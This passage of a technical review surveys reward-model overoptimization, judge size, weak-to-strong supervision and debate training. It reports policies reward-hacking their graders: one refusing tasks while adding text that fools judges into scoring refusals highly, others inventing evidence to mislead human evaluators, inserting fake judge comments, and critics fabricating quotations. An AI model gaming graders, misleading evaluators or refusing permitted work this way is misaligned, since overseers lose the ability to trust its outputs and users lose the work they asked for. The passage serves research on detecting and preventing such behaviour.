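The lower of two ceilings therefore applies, one from the KL budget and one from the data.

The proof of the KL ceiling starts with a standard inequality that relates averages under two distributions to the divergence between them. Let $R$ be the reward of the chosen response, and let $\mathbb{E}_0$ be an average under the starting policy. For any positive number $t$,

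$$t\Delta \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \le K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

The last step holds because the rewards are normally distributed. Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives the tightest bound, $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Intuitively, rewards far above the mean are very rare under the starting policy, so a policy must have a large KL divergence from it to make them common.

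The data ceiling comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different responses. A response that never appears in the comparisons has an expected reward of $\mu$, so choosing it gains nothing on average. Of the responses that do appear, at most $2pM$ on average are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of these. The best of $N$ independent normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of gaining nothing.

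The ceiling would be the same even if every comparison came with the exact gold rewards of both responses. Within this setting, a larger policy or reward model couldn't raise it either. But the ceiling is proportional to $\sigma$, so another possible reason why stronger policies gain less is that their outputs vary less in quality to begin with.

The data ceiling rises very slowly:

| Relevant comparisons ($pM$) | KL at which the two ceilings meet | Highest average gain |
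|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6 nats | 3.9σ |
| 1 million | 14.5 nats | 5.4σ |
| 1 billion | 21.4 nats | 6.5σ |
| 1 trillion | 28.3 nats | 7.5σ |

Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from a thousand to a million adds about 1.5σ, and another thousandfold increase adds less than 1.2σ. If only 1% of responses are relevant to a typical prompt, the developer must collect a hundred times as many comparisons as the first column shows.

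Setting the two ceilings equal shows how much data a KL budget needs:

$$M = \frac{e^K - 1}{2p}$$

Each extra nat of usable budget therefore requires about 2.7 times as much data. The growth is exponential because KL measures selection on a logarithmic scale. A policy with a budget of $K$ can pick roughly the best of $e^K$ responses, but identifying the best one requires information about roughly that many responses. With 1,000 relevant comparisons, going beyond 7.6 nats can't raise the ceiling, and the policy may use the extra KL to exploit the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in step with $\log(pM)$.

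They also show that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come close to the ceiling. Comparing every pair in a set of $m$ responses takes about $m^2/2$ comparisons, so $M$ comparisons can rank about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses. For large $M$, the logarithm of $\sqrt{2M}$ is about half the logarithm of $M$, so the gain that this method guarantees is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling.

### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

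To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then had each proxy select the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$.

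For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. This is good evidence that gains grow much more slowly than any ordinary power of the amount of data. It is weaker evidence for the square root, because $\log M$ alone explained 99.0% and the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. The evidence for the square root was clearer for the two larger proxies when they were trained on clean labels. The law also held when random noise changed about a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly looser.

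The experiment tests the shape of the law but not the value of the ceiling, because each curve had a free starting point and slope. The researchers also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training any policies, so it remains open whether the same law describes the peak of a reinforcement learning run.

### What the independent-Gaussian assumption leaves out

Real gold scores don't exactly follow a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues checked four prompts, and all four had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones. Such departures may not matter much for the KL ceiling. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that a ceiling proportional to $\sqrt{K}$ holds whenever extreme rewards are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer.

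A KL penalty gives little protection, however, if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in real quality. Suppose a worthless output receives a reward of one million. A policy that produces it once in 10,000 attempts raises its average reward by 100, while almost all of its outputs stay the same.

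Kwa and colleagues did not find clear signs of such extreme scores in two open reward models. They also searched for token sequences that would get unusually high rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. This suggests the failure is unlikely with those two reward models, but it doesn't rule out large errors in other kinds of grader.

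The independence assumption is probably the more serious simplification. In Aouad and colleagues' model, comparing two responses reveals nothing about any third response. Real reward models generalise, so learning that one proof with a missing step is bad can help them recognise many others. They may therefore learn more from their data than the ceiling allows.

Generalisation also spreads the reward model's mistakes. A reward model that has learned to favour long answers will overrate them on every prompt, and training will push the policy towards them. In the independent model, a policy that drifts towards responses missing from the comparisons only loses its gains, because those responses are average. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves eventually fall below the starting level. The law estimates how much improvement the data can support, but gives little indication of how bad the policy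 could become after that point.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies that danger using a related model, in which an agent maximises a fixed proxy over outcomes without any KL limit. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about which outcomes are good. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. These findings depend heavily on the assumption that competently pursuing an arbitrary goal leads to far worse outcomes than acting at random. That assumption is more plausible for an agent that can reshape its surroundings than for a model that writes summaries.

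Aouad and colleagues assume that developers choose all the comparisons before seeing any rewards, so their law does not cover those who keep collecting comparisons on the policy's latest outputs.

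## What happens when policy and judge differ in size

Early graders were often much smaller than the policies they trained, largely to save money. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters to train InstructGPT policies with up to 175 billion, 29 times as many. The smaller reward models saved a lot of compute, and OpenAI had found that training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. Human labellers still preferred the largest policy's outputs to those of the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. The reward models predicted the labellers' choices about 72% of the time, roughly as often as two labellers agreed.

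*Llama 2* (2023) gives a different reason for its choice of grader. Meta's team started each reward model from a checkpoint of the chat model so that the grader would have the same knowledge as the policy. A grader that lacks a fact can't distinguish a correct answer from a confident fabrication, so training may favour fabrications. The team also expected any improvement in the reward model to lead directly to a better chat model, other things being equal, but later experiments cast doubt on this.

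Some recent graders are very large. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the small model of its family, NVIDIA built a judge from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Only 22 billion are active for any one token, so the size ratio of policy to judge depends heavily on whether one counts total or active parameters. NVIDIA built the judge for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) from the same Qwen3 model. That judge reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them, and it compares every pair of outputs for a prompt. With 16 outputs, it would make 120 comparisons.

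One argument for large judges is that generative reward models, which write out their verdicts, seem to benefit more from size than scalar ones. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models outperformed generative ones on fixed benchmarks at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little even at 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 billion and 32 billion. But these benchmarks measure how well a judge grades, which may differ from how well it trains a policy.

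### Varying both sizes

The story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues are the most direct test, because they varied the size of both models. The judges ranged from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters and the policies from 0.6 billion to 8 billion, all from the Qwen3 family. Each judge learned to reproduce the 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator's verdicts on pairs of human-written stories. "Answer-only" judges gave a verdict immediately and learned from labelled examples. Reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned through GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts.

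The policies learned through online direct preference optimization (DPO). At each step the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and the judge compared them in both orders to offset any preference for the first or second position. The update then made the preferred story more likely relative to the other. Every ten steps the researchers saved new stories from the policy and used the gold evaluator's comparisons to give each version of the policy an Elo rating. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a 200-point lead to 76%.

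The six highest-rated pairings were:

| Policy size | Judge | Average of five best ratings | Peak rating | Peak step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 4B, answer-only | 1645 | 1736 | 450 |
| 4B | 14B, answer-only | 1630 | 1719 | 430 |
| 4B | 8B, answer-only | 1513 | 1549 | 460 |
| 4B | 8B, reasoning | 1488 | 1507 | 460 |
| 4B | 4B, answer-only | 1467 | 1488 | 420 |
| 4B | 14B, reasoning | 1437 | 1451 | 440 |

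Judges kept getting more useful as they grew larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, replacing an answer-only judge of the same size with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's peak score by 231 points, equivalent to winning about 79% of comparisons. Reasoning judges also improved with size, except that the 8-billion-parameter one slightly outperformed the 14-billion-parameter one.

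Yet an 8-billion-parameter policy paired with a judge half its size had the highest rating. It led the pairing with the 14-billion-parameter judge by only 17 points, which means winning about 52% of comparisons, and each pairing had one training run, so the two are best treated as tied. A developer could apparently get a similar result by doubling the policy's size or by more than tripling the judge's.

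Larger policies did worse over time under reasoning judges. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130. The largest policy still reached the highest peak of the four, so a developer who stopped training at the right step would have preferred it. Its early decline fits the worry that stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues caution that the curves don't identify the cause. The curves also don't necessarily conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that two policy sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence, because policies can reach the same divergence after different numbers of steps.

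The 4-billion-parameter policy had such a decline between steps 320 and 460. Its rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons, so they aren't on the table's scale.) The gold ratings imply that the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. The ratings were noisy, though, and ten steps before the end the gold rating was still 577.

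### Why accurate judges often trained worse policies

On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched pairings, all except the one with the smallest policy, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached the higher peak. The difference averaged 126 points across all eight pairings and was largest, at 302 points, for the largest policy. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge, which had reached 82.3% after more training.

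The most obvious explanation is that the accuracy test used only human-written stories, so a judge could become more accurate on those while becoming less accurate on stories the policy wrote.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but training does not. Suppose the gold evaluator prefers story $y^+$ to story $y^-$. Let $\Delta$ be how far training has raised the log-probability of $y^+$ relative to $y^-$. If the judge reverses the label, the gradient of the DPO loss changes by

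$$\beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta$$

where $\beta$ is the setting that controls how strongly DPO ties the policy to its starting point. The size and direction of this change depend on the pair. A judge whose mistakes all favour dramatic openings can therefore do more harm than an equally accurate judge whose mistakes are unrelated, much as systematic errors did more damage than random ones in Egashira and colleagues' experiments.

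The judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from. If swapping the order of the two stories changes the judge's verdict, the trainer discards the pair. Two equally accurate judges may therefore produce quite different training data for the policy.

Another possibility is that the judges, which GRPO rewarded for their verdicts, learned arguments that happened to give the right verdict on human stories but failed on the policy's. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives this idea some support. Its policy and judge were both Qwen models with 30 billion parameters, and training the judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts improved the policy's creative writing by 7%. Raychev and colleagues did not measure how much any of these effects contributed to their results.

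The comparison also depends on the gold evaluator, which is an answer-only Qwen3 model. Answer-only judges may have done better partly because their preferences were similar to the evaluator's. Larger judges may likewise have done better simply because they reproduced those preferences more closely. A policy could get high ratings despite an obvious flaw. When the policy and the answer-only judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak began with the same line. The gold evaluator could not detect this repetition because it compared only two stories at a time, both for the same prompt.

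Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compare stories from the best policies trained with answer-only judges and with reasoning judges. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 63%). The answer-only policy won 17 of 40 when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. This is too little evidence to confirm or reject the original ranking, and the comparison didn't test the effect of judge size. The main experiments were limited to creative writing, and the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned.

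### A small policy that misled much larger judges

A larger gold evaluator does not necessarily solve the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with about 120 billion parameters, as the gold judge to score responses to general instructions from 0 to 9. Qwen3 judges with 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters then learned from roughly 164,000 of these scores. Some gave a score immediately. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO. The study used these judges to train three policies, with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

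Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Most received top marks from the training judge while their gold scores fell. With larger judges, gold scores generally peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was larger than all three policies, did not prevent the fall.

With reasoning judges of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers read the outputs of one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge, and found that it had mostly stopped doing the tasks. It declined requests and added text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as the right response. The researchers found this strategy throughout the 100 examples they inspected.

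The gold judge was about 15 times the size of this policy and 30 times the size of the judge used to train the policy, yet it gave these outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the strategy. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. In the benchmark's creative writing section, GPT-4.1 chose the policy's outputs over Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 89.6% of comparisons, which put the policy above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of outputs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, again by misleading the judge. The two Qwen policies trained with reasoning judges did not match the Llama policy on the benchmark, so success against one judge did not always transfer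 to another.

Neither the training judge's size nor its accuracy predicted these results. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge, the non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, and training against it produced ordinary reward hacking. The reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9, but training against it produced a policy that also fooled the gold judge. Another reasoning judge, with 8 billion parameters, was trained with GRPO without first learning to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. It scored 86.0, but its policies showed ordinary reward hacking.

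The length of the judge's reasoning mattered too. When Liu and colleagues trained judges to reason for an average of 43 tokens instead of 982, agreement fell from 89.3 to 79.9 and the policies' hacking became more visible to the gold judge.

The smaller judge may have inherited the gold judge's weaknesses by learning to reason like it. A policy that learned to fool the smaller judge would then also fool the gold judge. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly, and GPT-4.1 was vulnerable even though it hadn't taught either judge. But the explanation could also account for why their results seem to contradict those of Raychev and colleagues, whose reasoning judges usually did worse than answer-only ones. In each study, the policies with the highest gold scores were trained with the judges whose own training most resembled how the gold judge worked. Those scores may therefore partly reflect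 similarity between the two judges rather than the quality of the outputs.

### When a small grader is enough

A small grader can still be useful if its task is narrow and it has learned from a stronger model. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy of about 8 billion parameters to follow instructions with several constraints. Programs checked constraints on length, format and keywords, and a language model checked those that require understanding, such as a requested style. Each part gave a score of 0 or 1, and the reward was the average.

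The usual language model was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. To replace it, Peng and colleagues collected 130,000 of its judgements and used them to train a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They then compared the policies that different graders produced on three instruction-following benchmarks:

| Model checking the non-program constraints | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
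|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reasoning | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| 7B, reasoning, trained on the 32B model's judgements | 80.0 | 52.7 | 70 |
| 7B, reasoning, without that training | 77.1 | 49.0 | 72 |
| 72B, non-reasoning | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71 |
| None (programs only) | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |
| Policy before this training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |

On IFEval, the specially trained small grader produced about 70% as much improvement as the 32-billion-parameter grader. It also did better than a model ten times its size, perhaps because the larger model had to check all the constraints at once without reasoning step by step. The ranking is less clear on CFBench, where all four language models gave nearly the same result. Programs can check IFEval's constraints, which makes it a cleaner test than another judge's opinion but also means it gives little direct evidence about constraints such as style.

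The small grader also used much less compute. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 180 seconds to grade a batch on eight graphics processors, roughly 80% of the time for each training step. The 7-billion-parameter model took 120 seconds on one processor, about a twelfth of the processor time.

Grader size may matter for a different reason when the reward is how predictable a second model finds the policy's text, as in Gorbett and Shirazi's experiments. Let $\phi$ be the second model and $\pi$ the policy. If the reward adds up $\phi$'s log-probabilities over a whole response, its expected value is

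$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log \phi(y)] = -H(\pi) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \phi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. Training thus pulls the policy towards the text that the second model would write, while also making its outputs less varied. This makes the grader more like a teacher that the policy imitates. A strong grader should help because its own writing is worth copying, but there is no obvious reason for the policy to improve much beyond it.

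Gorbett and Shirazi trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters using eight graders, including the control with random parameters. Results did not improve consistently with grader size. The largest grader, with about 4 billion parameters, tied for the best result. The smallest real grader, with 270 million, gave the weakest result apart from the control, but judges still preferred the trained policy to the original in over 59% of comparisons. When the grader was a frozen copy of the policy, they preferred the trained policy in 63%, and a larger grader from the same family brought no additional gain.

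The smallest grader improved a policy nearly twice its size. But this grader had already been trained to follow instructions, while the policy had only been trained to predict text, so the grader could still give useful feedback despite having fewer parameters. The evidence is limited to policies with at most 1.5 billion parameters and to evaluations by other language models. The paper also gives different names for its main grader in the text and the appendix.

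### What the ratio can predict

In the 16 pairings of policy and judge that Raychev and colleagues tested, the quality that the policy reached depended far more on the two models' sizes than on the ratio between them. They fitted a simple formula to the pairings' gold ratings. For answer-only judges, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 Elo points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. Doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged but adds 312 points, enough to win about 86% of comparisons. Doubling the policy while halving the judge quadruples the ratio but adds only 40 points, or about 3 with reasoning judges. These results come from a small set of experiments, and extending them to much larger models would be risky.

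The ratio may be more useful for predicting when training will start to go wrong. Under a fixed reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments larger non-reasoning judges delayed the decline. A developer who increases the policy's size but keeps the same judge should therefore start checking real quality earlier. The developer still has to measure how many steps are safe, because the judge's training method can change that number as much as the judge's size does.

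Using a judge larger than the policy also doesn't guarantee that high scores are deserved. The policy that misled gpt-oss-120b was far smaller than that judge and had never trained against it. A developer choosing between graders would learn more by having people read a sample of the current policy's outputs and checking which grader's mistakes favour the behaviour that training is making more common.

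## Weaker judges training stronger policies

A judge that solves fewer problems than the policy can still help improve it. The judge may recognise good solutions that it couldn't have written, a critic may point out errors that the judge would have missed, or the policy may already be able to do the task and need only a rough signal of what the developer wants. These explanations lead to different expectations about how much a weak judge can improve a policy.

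### What a strong model learns from weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem with ordinary supervised training. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

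The ceiling is the larger student model's score when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its labels came from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Changing the loss to encourage confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

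Burns and colleagues suggest that the student does not need to learn the task from its supervisor, because pretraining has already taught it most of what it needs. The labels only have to bring that knowledge out. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a precise version of this for regression, where the model predicts a number. Let $f$ be the truth, $w$ the weak labels and $s$ the student's predictions. Then

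$$\|s-f\|^2 \le \|w-f\|^2 - \|s-w\|^2$$

The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the amount they still disagree after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.12. This holds, for example, when the functions the student can learn form a convex set containing the truth and training selects the one closest to the weak labels. If the student is flexible enough to copy every mistake, it ends up with $s = w$ and the guaranteed gain is zero. The improvement therefore depends on the truth being easier for the student to represent than the supervisor's errors.

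The method worked much less well when the student was a reward model. Burns and colleagues found that it generalised particularly poorly on OpenAI's ChatGPT preference data, and even their best methods left most of the gap open. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests such reward models under a shift in preferences, where gains on familiar data can fail to carry over. A developer therefore can't count on turning a weak grader into a strong one by having it label data for a larger model.

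These experiments also leave out a difficulty of reinforcement learning, where a policy can move towards the outputs that its grader gets wrong.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this movement with human evaluators. They trained three policies of 7 billion parameters. Two answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers, and the third wrote programs. One question-answering policy's reward model was trained on human judgements of such answers, and the other's on people's general preferences between chatbot replies. The programming policy's reward depended on passing the two simplest unit tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The correlation between this reward and people's ratings was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between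 one person's ratings and another's.

After training, 45 people evaluated the policies' outputs. They had three minutes for each answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for each program.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | False positive rate | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
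| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | up 18.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed. The question-answering policies had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and the programming policy wrote less readable code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. Wen and colleagues also tried a method that had detected deliberately planted deception almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on these policies.

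These policies misled their evaluators rather than surpassing them at the task. The evaluators were weak because they had little time, and people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers for the reading questions. What the policies learned from either a reward model or a pair of tests was enough to mislead evaluators who had played no part in training.

### A weak judge on its own

The Gemini experiment most clearly measures how far a policy can improve under a weak judge. When the frozen judge was the only grader, the policy's validation accuracy peaked at 72.6% before reward hacking lowered it. The judge's own accuracy on the same problems was 66.7%, about six points below that peak.

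Kenton and colleagues compared this run with one in which a trained critic helped the judge and another in which a program checked the policy's final answers against the reference answers.

| Source of reward | Peak validation accuracy | Gap recovered, from the judge's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 56% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | 76% |
| Answer checking | 77.3% | 100% |

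The last column applies Burns and colleagues' measure, with the judge as supervisor and answer checking as the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues instead start from the judge-only peak and report that the critic recovered 45% of the remaining gap. On either calculation, the policy gained most of its lead over the judge without a critic. Much of that lead must come from the policy's own ability, since answer checking only marks answers right or wrong and still raised the policy to 77.3%. The study did not include a run with random rewards, which would have shown how much of the early improvement depended on the judge.

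However, training with this judge did not keep the policy's performance at its peak. The policy began inserting comments into its solutions that were written as if by the judge or an imaginary critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The policy also declared problems flawed and relied on authoritative language. Meanwhile, the judge's visible responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

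Tricks that fool the judge may be easier to learn than mathematics. When the researchers trained on a fifth of the problems, the gap between training and validation reward widened a lot under answer checking but only slightly under the judge, possibly because a comment that fools the judge on one problem will fool it on most others, while a method for solving one problem may not help with the next.

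Changing the format of the judge's task did not help. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge had to choose the better of two solutions. When the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell more sharply.

### Adding a critic with the opposite reward

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018, supporting it with an analogy to complexity theory. Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) claimed the first success, on two-choice questions about long passages. The researchers assigned each debater a side, so a debater had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

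In the Gemini experiment, a single policy plays two roles under different prompts, with no assigned sides. As the generator it writes a solution, and as the critic it writes a short critique of that solution. The judge reads both before voting on the solution. If $r$ is the share of votes for the solution, the generator earns $r$ and the critic earns $1-r$. The game is constant-sum because the two rewards always add up to 1, so one role can gain only at the other's expense.

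For each problem, the trainer picks one turn at random, generates any earlier turns once, and samples several alternatives for the chosen turn. Only those alternatives contribute to the update. Kenton and colleagues explain that after training, a developer would keep only the generator's first answer and discard the rest of the debate.

When the judge works alone, a policy can exploit any flaw it finds in the judge. A critic can counter this because it earns more reward for exposing errors the judge might miss. But it also earns more for persuading the judge to reject a correct solution, so adding a critic can replace false positives with false negatives.

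Kenton and colleagues checked whether the judge was getting worse by using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to compare its verdicts with the reference answers.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. Later in training, 65 of 100 are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 28 of the 35 wrong ones. The average reward (the share of solutions accepted) has risen from 0.72 to 0.91, but the MCC has fallen to 0.28.

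The coefficient rescales $J$, the gap between the true and false positive rates, according to how often solutions are correct and how often the judge accepts them. If $p$ is now the share of correct solutions and $a$ is the share that the judge accepts,

$$\mathrm{MCC} = J\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}$$

so the two always have the same sign. A falling MCC is a warning that the reward is losing its connection with correctness, even while it still favours correct solutions.

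With the judge alone, the MCC fell steadily. With the critic, it stayed stable for much longer, the reward rose less, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of declining. Avoiding that decline is more useful in practice than the extra two points of peak accuracy, because a developer with no reference answers can't tell when to stop training.

It is also the better-supported result. The study pooled three judge-only runs, four debate runs with different critic settings and one run with answer checking. It reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but the researchers acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. Debate was also slower, because only about half of each batch trained the generator and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

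The critic apparently has to learn along with the generator, since a frozen critic did no better than no critic in preliminary runs. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together are still a fixed grader, which a policy can learn to exploit. However, Kenton and colleagues also cite a study in which a critic improved accuracy under best-of-$n$ selection but optimising the critic added little. Best-of-$n$ selects from what the starting model already writes, which may not include the exploits that make a trained critic necessary.

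The rewards affected the models' behavior more than the instructions did. Training made the critic equally relentless whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against every solution. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore them and reached about the same peak performance as before. This is a mild test of misalignment, because the generator only had to overcome a prompt and could earn more reward by solving the problem.

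### A judge that can barely solve the problems

The researchers then turned off the judge's hidden reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than fifty words. They tested the judge alone, with a critique, and with a critique followed by the generator's rebuttal.

Each added turn slowed the fall in the judge's MCC and improved the policy's validation accuracy. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a policy nearly as accurate as the one the standard judge trained with a critique. The standard judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, perhaps because its performance was already holding up. A judge that can't work through a problem has to rely on the debaters for the mathematics, so here the policy supplied much of the ability needed to grade its own work.

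The transcripts are less reassuring than the accuracy figures. The critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator replied in bold type and capitals, with accusations of its own. Yet the judge paid more attention to mathematical details after a rebuttal than after a critique alone, possibly because false claims are much less persuasive when the other side can answer them.

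### Critics that fool the judge

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of critiques. Without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed. In the main experiments, the researchers capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so the cap may also prevent some sound objections.

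The capped critic still raised easy objections. Sometimes it pointed to a step that the generator had skipped, and sometimes it objected that the problem did not say whether a number was real or complex. It conceded often at the start of training but rarely by the end. The researchers think that training with debate leads players to hack the judge by default, unless something restrains them.

Spurious critiques don't always stop the policy from learning. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent project that trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen policy on easier competition problems. The critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, yet the generator's accuracy increased. A critic that attacks every solution mostly causes false negatives. If the judge then accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.15, which is low but still positive. The policy's prior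 ability probably also accounts for much of the gain in accuracy. It could already solve most of the problems, but a 768-token limit on its reasoning had held it back.

Debate also did worse than answer checking, by 2.6 points at the peak. To see when learning ended, the researchers had generators and critics from different points in training play against one another. The critic showed no clear improvement after about a quarter of training, and the generator showed none after about 40%, when validation accuracy also levelled off.

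Two further experiments suggest that the judge was partly what limited progress. Both trained only the critic, using the reference answers, on solutions from a frozen model. When the critic was rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so fairly well. When it was rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The critic could tell many right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble convincing the judge. The judge may have been too noisy to learn from or too unlikely to change its verdict.

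### When the critic knows more than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines the critic's contribution without training any policy. A stronger model wrote solutions to code and logic problems, then acted as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with each solution. A weaker model judged the solutions. Unlike the critic in the Gemini experiment, this one could endorse a solution and gained no reward for attacking it.

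The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two scores, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. Each score balances how many of those solutions the judge finds against how often it is right when it claims to have found one. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, later added mathematics and gave results for all eight combinations:

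| Task | Critic / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
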